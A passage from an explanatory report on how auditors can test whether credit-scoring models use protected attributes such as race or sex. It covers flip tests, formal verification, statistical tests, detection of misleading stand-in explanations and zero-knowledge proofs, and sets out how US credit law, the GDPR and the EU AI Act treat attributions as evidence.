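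The formula underestimates the number of queries needed when the effect peaks at the edge of the range, because half of the interval around the peak then lies outside the range. With ten inputs, the peak can be in a corner, where only 1/1,024 of the surrounding region lies inside the range. The same sensitivity would then require about 22 million random queries.

A regular grid avoids this problem. If the auditor divides each input's range into thirds and tests the midpoints in every combination, the test takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries and can't miss an effect of 0.01. For a single input, three queries are enough.

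Even so, the result covers only inputs near one case, and it depends on L. An auditor who can only query the model has to rely on the developer's value for L. An auditor who has the weights can calculate a bound on L, though it may be too loose to be useful.

### Proving that a decision cannot change

Formal verification covers infinitely many cases at once. A verifier analyses the model's formula and tries to prove that changing the protected input never changes the decision. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that proving a network's label can't change over a set of inputs is NP-hard in general, although verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years.

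*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the method with a small network that hires an applicant if its output is above zero. The inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. This gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender.

1. The verifier calculates a range that must contain the outputs of all the women, and another for all the men. For the full set of applicants, these ranges are too wide to settle the question.
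2. It splits the applicants by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the women's outputs lie between 1.49 and 2.65 and the men's between 1.0 and 2.36. The network hires all of them, so gender can't change the decision for these 12 pairs, which are 40% of the total.
3. It keeps splitting the rest. An interview score of 3 adds six certified pairs. But with a score of 1 and three years of experience, the network hires the woman and rejects the man, so a complete proof is impossible.

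The certificate in step 2 covers decisions but not scores. Men and women may still get different scores, so the certificate may not hold if the employer raises the cut-off from 0 to 1.2. To certify functional non-use for the score itself, a verifier would have to prove that the two scores are equal in every pair.

FairQuant, the tool based on this method, found changed decisions in all 32 networks tested. The table shows four of these networks. The percentages weight every possible combination of inputs equally, no matter how few real people have it.

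| Data and protected input | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Decision never changes | Decision always changes | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 6 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 300 | 87.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| German credit, age | 20 | 10 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Census income, gender | 13 | 200 | 24.8% | 0% | 75.2% |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The largest network took under two minutes, while a network one-fiftieth of its size was still mostly undecided after eight minutes. Part of the undecided share comes from the verifier's settings, which make it stop splitting a small region once it finds a changed decision there.

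*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that an older verifier had even less success, certifying none of 25 classifiers. It found changed decisions in 19 and left six undecided. The verifiers were mostly right not to certify these networks, because the developers had trained them with the protected attribute as an input and the networks used it.

A network that really ignores the attribute is a better test of whether a verifier can certify non-use. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* made five such networks by setting all the weights from the age input to zero. The tool proved non-use for two of them within a 30-minute limit, one with 10 hidden neurons and one with 9, and the second proof finished only two seconds before the limit. An auditor could have established non-use immediately by checking that those weights were zero. According to the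 paper, the proofs apply to an idealized version of the network and don't automatically cover rounding errors in the software that runs it.

Some tools certify one person at a time. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) rates a network by the share of inputs for which its tool can prove that changing a sensitive attribute doesn't change the decision. For one person and a yes/no attribute, running the model twice is enough to show whether the decision changes. A proof adds information when it also covers everyone with nearly the same income, age and so on. For networks too large for exact proofs, the tool uses sampling to give a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

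Tree ensembles, which are common in finance, are easier to analyse in one respect. They compare inputs with fixed thresholds, so they divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score. Earlier tools searched for one pair of regions that differ only in the protected inputs and get clearly different scores. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate how many regions belong to such a pair, to within a chosen margin of error and confidence level. They tested their tool on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. The count helps a developer compare two versions of a model, but it gives a region with no applicants the same weight as one with thousands.

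### Building the guarantee into the model

When verification finds a decision that changes with a protected attribute, a developer can try to repair the network. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) start from a list of people whose decisions depend on such an attribute. They calculate ranges for the network's internal values across versions of each person that differ only in that attribute, train the network to narrow those ranges, and then solve for a last layer that gives all versions of a person the same decision. The resulting proof covers only the people on the list, but on average the repair removed about 96% of the unfairness in the full data sets and 93% across the whole input space.

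Zhang and Sun begin with an untrained network that a verifier has proved fair, and train it in steps that preserve its fairness. The trained network needs no verification, and the guarantee covers every possible input.

Such a network makes the same decisions as some model that never receives the attribute, so deleting the attribute's column would give the same guarantee more simply. Using the attribute during training is worthwhile only if it improves what the model learns from the other inputs. The averaging method of Grabowicz and colleagues does this when it keeps the model from using postcode as a proxy for race.

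### Tests that use only data

An auditor who can't run the model may still have records of past applications and scores. A conditional-independence test on these records checks whether knowing a person's group helps predict the score once all the other inputs are known. In one such test, the generalized covariance measure (GCM), the auditor predicts both the score and the group from the other inputs, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. If a lender favours women in one district and men in another, these correlations can cancel, and the test can miss that the score depends on gender.

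Even an ideal test of this kind establishes only conditional statistical non-use. Where group always matches district, it would clear the lender who scores people by group alone. The usual tests also take non-use as the null hypothesis, so they limit how often they report use by mistake but not how often they miss it. A small sample can therefore produce a clean result because the test had little chance of detecting anything. To certify non-use, the auditor would need to show that the test would probably have detected any use large enough to matter.

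Researchers more often apply these tests to the real outcome, such as whether people repaid their loans. The result then concerns predictive non-use, not whether the lender's model uses the input. A common approach, LOCO, trains one model with the input and one without it, then compares their errors. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) say in *MinShap* that LOCO and GCM can both perform poorly when inputs depend strongly on one another or interact.

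Their alternative takes the smallest of the contributions in the Shapley formula instead of averaging them. An input's contribution is how much the best possible prediction improves when that input is added to a set of other inputs. In their example, the second input is a noisy copy of the first, the third is a noisy copy of the second, and the outcome is a noisy copy of the third, so anyone who knows the third input can ignore the other two. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, which give credit to the two unnecessary inputs. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly identify the third input as the only necessary one.

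The minimum is reliable only if an input that adds nothing to some set of inputs also adds nothing to any larger set. XOR breaks this rule because neither input helps predict the output alone, but each determines it once the other is known. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that the data contain no accidental cancellations.

That assumption doesn't exclude the insurance example from the first section, in which a driver's taste for red cars is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is group membership. A does not predict accidents by itself, so its smallest contribution is zero, and MinShap would therefore classify it as redundant. But the best prediction requires A, because an insurer who knows X can subtract A to recover U, which predicts accidents. The problem arises because U is missing from the data, as important causes often are.

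Zheng and Raskutti report that MinShap selects inputs more accurately and consistently than LOCO and GCM, which makes it useful to a developer deciding whether race can be left out of a model.

### How much must any accurate model rely on the input?

Many models can be about equally accurate. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose measuring reliance across all of them. A model's reliance on an input is its error after replacing that input with random values from the population, divided by its original error. A ratio of 1 means the replacement leaves the error unchanged. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest ratio among all models of a given type whose error is below a chosen limit.

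In the town where group always matches district, if 90% of people in district 1 repay their loans and 90% in district 0 do not, a model that predicts repayment from district is wrong 10% of the time, and so is one that predicts it from group. Randomizing group leaves the first model's error at 10% but raises the second's to 50%. Among yes/no models with an error of 10%, reliance on group therefore ranges from 1 to 5.

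The lower end of the range shows that a lender doesn't need the group flag to be accurate. An accurate lender might still rely on the flag heavily, as the upper end shows, so accuracy alone can't rule out that reliance. If the upper end were also 1, no accurate model of that type would gain accuracy from the flag. That result could help an auditor who knows the deployed model's type and error but has no access to the model itself.

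But reliance here means a loss of accuracy, so a model could still change individual decisions based on group if the resulting errors balanced out. Raskutti and colleagues therefore link model reliance to predictive relevance, which they distinguish from functional use.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

| Evidence | What a clean result establishes | What the auditor needs | What remains possible |
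|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't receive the column | Functional non-use of that column | The model's list of inputs | Use of proxies |
| No changed decision in 3,000 random flip tests | At most about 0.1% of decisions in that population would change, with 95% confidence | The ability to run the model | Rare changes, effects in other populations, use of proxies |
| No changed score on a grid around one case | No effect above a chosen size near that case | The ability to run the model and a limit on how fast its score changes | Use in other cases |
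| Formal verification of decisions | No changed decision anywhere in the verified region | The model's weights or trees | Different scores with the same decision, use of proxies |
| Conditional-independence test on scores | At best, conditional statistical non-use | Past inputs and scores | Use that only unrecorded combinations would reveal, undetected weak effects |
| LOCO, GCM or MinShap on outcomes | At best, that an accurate model doesn't need the input | Past inputs and outcomes | Use by the deployed model |
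| Model class reliance with an upper end of 1 | No accurate model of that type gains accuracy from the input | Past inputs and outcomes, and the deployed model's type and error | Changed decisions whose errors balance out |

Computing SHAP on data with shuffled columns gives a bound on average error, and this bound also depends on running the model. If a concept has no column of its own, removing it from a network's activations can test whether the network relies on it.

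Flip tests on scores are a natural first check for a forbidden column that the model still receives. They take little compute, they don't require access to the weights, and one changed score is enough to show that the model uses the column. Formal verification is worth the effort when an auditor must also rule out rare score changes. Neither method addresses proxies, which require the methods that compare inputs with group membership.

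### What the auditor has to control

An audit result applies to the model the auditor tested, and the bank may use a different one. An attribution result also depends on the background data and the code that computes the explanation. A party that controls these things can produce attributions that hide the deployed model's reliance on the forbidden attribute. The auditor should therefore choose the background data, run independent code and confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

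A flip test needs no background data or explanation code, so the auditor has fewer things to check. The auditor can check the model by rerunning a random sample of 3,000 past applications and comparing the results with the decisions customers received. If all 3,000 match, the formula from the flip test gives 95% confidence that the tested model would fail to reproduce at most about 0.1% of past decisions. The auditor should draw the sample from the bank's complete records, not from a file the bank selected for the audit.

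The test should also cover every step between the application and the decision. If a bank scores everyone the same way but applies a different cut-off to each group, a flip test on the score alone will not detect that the decision depends on group membership.

Auditors with more access can use stronger methods. Those who can only submit inputs can run flip tests and grids. Those with the weights can inspect them or try to verify the model, and those with the training data can check which people are missing from it.

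Hansen and Loftus simulate 2,000 job seekers, of whom 63% in one gender group and 23% in the other apply for a job. A hiring model learns only from those who apply. An auditor who tests the model on similar data, without knowing how people came to be included in it, may miss unfairness that arose before anyone applied. Hansen and Loftus conclude that auditors can't reach valid conclusions from a model's inputs and outputs alone, and must also consider where the data came from and the causal relationships behind it. This is true for discrimination in a whole hiring process, but an auditor checking only whether the model functionally uses a column needs just its inputs and outputs.

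### Detecting misleading explanations

Sometimes the company provides the explanation and the auditor has to decide whether to trust it. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that explains a complex model by supplying a simple stand-in, such as a small decision tree. The auditor has the stand-in, the data of customers who complained and the decisions they received.

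FRAUD-Detect checks how well the stand-in model reproduces the real decisions in each group. An honest stand-in should make similar mistakes for both groups. A deceptive one hides the gap in approval rates by approving too many people in one group or too few in the other, so the method measures how much the pattern of mistakes differs between groups. In experiments on COMPAS, census and bank data, the difference in this measure between honest and deceptive stand-ins reached 0.6 or more. A company that knew about the test could evade it only by leaving a gap of more than 10 percentage points in the stand-in's approval rates, which would defeat much of the purpose of the deception.

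A stand-in built without intent to deceive can still understate the real model's unfairness. Suppose the real model's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for one group than for the other. In both groups, the stand-in approves 90% of the people the real model approved and 10% of those it rejected. The stand-in's gap is then 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points, 4 fewer than the real model's. An auditor therefore can't treat every discrepancy as fraud.

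The auditor in this setting could also calculate the 20-point gap directly from the decisions about customers. FRAUD-Detect is useful for judging whether the company's account is honest, but the decisions are better evidence of unequal treatment. The method applies to stand-in models, not to Shapley attributions. The closest equivalent for Shapley attributions is checking that each person's attributions add up to the score the company gave.

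### Proofs that keep the model secret

Companies often refuse deeper access because their models are trade secrets. Cryptography can partly address this. *FairProof* (2024) lets a customer check a fairness certificate for their own case without seeing the model's weights.

The company has the weights, so it calculates the certificate. For each possible value of the sensitive attribute, it finds a distance by which the customer's other inputs can change without changing the decision. The certificate is the smallest of these distances. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for three ethnic groups, the certificate is 0.1, and within that distance the decision is the same no matter which group the form records. An exact calculation would take time exponential in the number of hidden neurons, so the system uses a faster method.

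The customer has no reason to trust a number that the company calculated in private. The company therefore publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the certificate follows from the committed weights while learning nothing else about them. If the company later changes the weights, they will no longer match the commitment.

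This protects the customer only if the company also proves that the decision came from the committed model. The proof doesn't check whether the application data is accurate, and it can't detect an employee overriding the result. Each certificate covers only inputs close to one customer's, so even thousands of them would not establish that the model never uses the attribute.

An auditor with confidential access can get some of the same protection with less effort by recording a fingerprint of the model file during the audit and comparing it with the file on the company's servers afterwards.

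## Do laws and regulators accept attributions as evidence of non-use?

A lender accused of discrimination might want to show a court that race has an attribution of zero in its model. Whether that helps depends on which legal rule is at issue, because different rules call for different evidence. Credit law forbids some reasons for a decision, in some cases forbids unjustified effects as well, and separately requires lenders to explain refusals.

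### Forbidden reasons and forbidden effects

Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a forbidden attribute. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without a good justification.

Functional non-use comes closest to ruling out disparate treatment. If changing the recorded race never changes a score, the recorded race can't have been a reason for a refusal. This standard seems stricter than the law requires in one respect. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating "against any applicant", and a model that uses race only for combinations of inputs that nobody has may never have harmed an applicant.

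In another respect, functional non-use is too lenient, because a lender can deliberately choose a permitted input as a stand-in for race. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a blog on financial law, adopting neutral criteria as proxies still counts as intentional disparate treatment under the act.

A disparate impact claim starts with a comparison of outcomes between groups, so a lender with marginal statistical non-use would defeat it at the first step. If outcomes differ, the lender has to justify how it makes its decisions. Predictive non-use matters then because a lender that could predict repayment equally well without an input will struggle to justify using it.

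The table shows both ideas applied to the town where group always matches district. The attributions are average absolute interventional SHAP values. For lenders that don't receive group, it is added as an input they ignore.

| How the lender scores people | Attribution of group | Gap between groups | Was group a reason? | Unequal effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By group | 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes |
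| By district, chosen because it predicts repayment | 0 | 1 | no | yes, so the lender has to justify it |
| By district, chosen to keep one group out | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |

The last two lenders use the same formula, so they would get the same attributions, pass the same flip tests and have the same proof of functional non-use. Yet only one has treated people differently because of their group. No test of the model can show which one, but emails and meeting notes might.

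### US equal credit law after the 2026 rule

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, age and other attributes in 1976. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" these attributes. That phrase readily covers disparate treatment, but the main dispute has become whether it also covers disparate impact.

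From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test". It based this on the act's legislative history, including a Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. An official comment added that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged on this ground. Under that reading, someone could compare outcomes to challenge both lenders that score by district, and an attribution of zero for group would not have rebutted the challenge.

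The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, abandoned that reading in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes that the act doesn't authorize disparate-impact claims, arguing that it lacks the effects-based language the Supreme Court has found in some other discrimination statutes. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

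The rule's effective date is 21 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. The rule also does not change other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which matters for mortgages, and Financial Services Perspectives notes that the rule does not affect state laws either.

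If courts accept the new reading, the lender that chose district because it predicts repayment will not be liable under the federal act over a car loan or a credit card, but the lender that chose it to keep one group out still will be. Lenders will then have more reason to present a small attribution as a defence, because the only dispute left will be over why they made a decision. But the attribution for race is weakest as evidence in the cases where that dispute is likely to arise. Few lenders would openly feed race into a model, so the plausible cases of disparate treatment involve proxies, and in those cases the attribution for race is zero whatever the lender intended.

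The masked bank from the discussion of proxies offers loans to the black applicants least likely to accept them, which makes it hard to challenge under either kind of claim. There is no gap between the groups in the offers they receive. Holding the bank liable would require showing that somebody designed the rule to work this way, or at least comparing the loans that people actually took out.

### Reasons for a refusal

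The act also requires creditors to give rejected applicants specific written reasons. Attributions seem well suited to this, because a lender can rank a model's inputs by how much each one lowered the applicant's score and give the highest-ranked ones as the reasons.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models are too complex to explain easily. It said that lenders have the same duty to explain a refusal whatever technology they use, and that they may not use a model if they can't give accurate reasons. It quoted two requirements for credit scoring systems from the official commentary on Regulation B. The reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the notice must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

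In a footnote, the circular came close to taking a position on attribution. It said that some creditors rely on "various post-hoc explanation methods", that these methods only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation. It did not name or approve a particular method.

The footnote's description fits a simple stand-in model better than SHAP. An exact interventional SHAP value is an average of the real model's scores, not an approximation of the model, although the software usually estimates it by sampling. A lender can validate the estimate by drawing more samples and checking that the attributions add up correctly, but neither check would show that the input with the largest attribution was the principal reason for the refusal.

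The lender from the earlier example, which subtracts 0.3 from women's scores and grants loans at 0.5, could explain refusals by comparing applicants with people who only just qualified. These are women earning 80,000 and men earning 50,000. A woman who earns 60,000 scores 0.3, which is 0.2 too low. If half of the comparison group are women, the explanation attributes −0.15 to sex and −0.05 to income. If 90% are women, it attributes −0.03 to sex and −0.17 to income. The main reason in her notice changes from sex to income, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. In both cases, she would have got the loan if the form had recorded her as a man.

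The other requirement, that reasons relate only to factors the system scored, is a strong argument against using conditional SHAP for refusal notices. Conditional SHAP can assign importance to a column that the model never reads, so a lender could give applicants a reason that played no part in the decision.

Even an accurate notice is poor evidence of non-use, because it lists only the principal reasons. Suppose a woman scores 0.48, and four permitted inputs each lower her score by at least 0.1 while her sex lowers it by 0.05. A notice with four reasons would leave out her sex, even though she would have been approved without that 0.05 reduction. The circular cited court decisions that said the duty to explain discourages creditors from discriminating. That is a reasonable hope, but a lender that discriminates anyway is unlikely to disclose it in the notice.

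The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, so lenders no longer have the agency's explicit guidance on complex models, including the footnote about validating explanations. They must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the act and Regulation B. The rule of April 2026 concerned disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, not this duty. A notice that was right for one version of a model may be wrong after the lender retrains it.

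### The Court of Justice on automated credit scores

In the European Union, the duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22.

An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the company hadn't explained the assessment adequately. The company then pointed to the data it had already disclosed, which, according to heise online's *ECJ*, showed very good creditworthiness. The refusal remained a mystery. (A list of attributions would at least have exposed the gap, since by completeness the attributions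 have to account for the whole score.)

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses someone's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The press release mentions no attribution method.

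This is a demand for reasons, but it has more to do with non-use than the American notice does. A company that tells someone which data it used implies that it didn't use the rest. If it lists only the inputs with nonzero attributions, it could leave out an input the model used but whose effects cancelled or whose value matched the baseline. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude an explanation based on a stand-in model, or on attributions averaged over many retrained models, unless the company can show that the explanation fits the model that produced the score.

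The suggested information about changes in the data is close to a flip test. The woman who earns 60,000 would have received a different result if either her income had been 80,000 or her sex had been recorded as male. She can't learn either fact from an attribution of −0.17 for income. But a company could truthfully report only the income change and hide the penalty for women. The press release doesn't specify which changes a company should report, so an applicant who suspects discrimination would do well to ask specifically about the forbidden attribute.

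In a March 2025 letter to the finance industry, the Austrian data protection authority explained how it would apply the judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It expects a high standard, so a general description of how credit scoring works will probably not be enough, and the explanation has to concern the individual's own case. By that standard, a chart of average attributions over all customers would fail, but attributions for that individual could form part of an adequate answer. The authority also quotes the Court's view that a detailed description of every step would be inadequate, because people couldn't understand it. It says it can fine companies that breach the duty to inform.

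Companies can't avoid these obligations by citing trade secrets. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment concerns what the applicant learns, so it doesn't create a general right to audit.

In an earlier judgment, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The bank in that case refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The scoring company may therefore have to explain its score and can't pass that duty entirely to the bank. Its explanation would cover only the score, not the cut-offs the bank applies to it.

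### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on systems that the act classifies as high-risk. National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment among these systems. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the company that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify a method of explanation, and it requires neither a comparison between groups nor proof that the system ignored any information. Like the principal reasons in an American notice, the "main elements" could leave out a small penalty that decided the outcome.

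Article 86 covers decisions that a company makes on the basis of a system's output, so it would still apply to a bank that had an employee approve each result. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR governs cases like Dun & Bradstreet's.

In December 2026, applicants can't yet use Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for credit assessment and most other stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including Article 13, which covers transparency towards the companies that use a system. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the act but depends on it. The European Commission explained in slides from December 2025, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody has to give the explanation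 that Article 86 requires.

Some credit models may be exempt for longer. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Banks retrain their models regularly, so how long those models stay exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

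The act's duties on bias resemble an audit more than its right to an explanation does. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and correct them. That requires knowing which groups people belong to, but the GDPR restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The original act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect bias. The European Union's amending regulation now extends the exception to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and under the same safeguards.

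This exception may help audits more than the right to an explanation does, because it can give banks lawful access to the group data they need to look for proxies.
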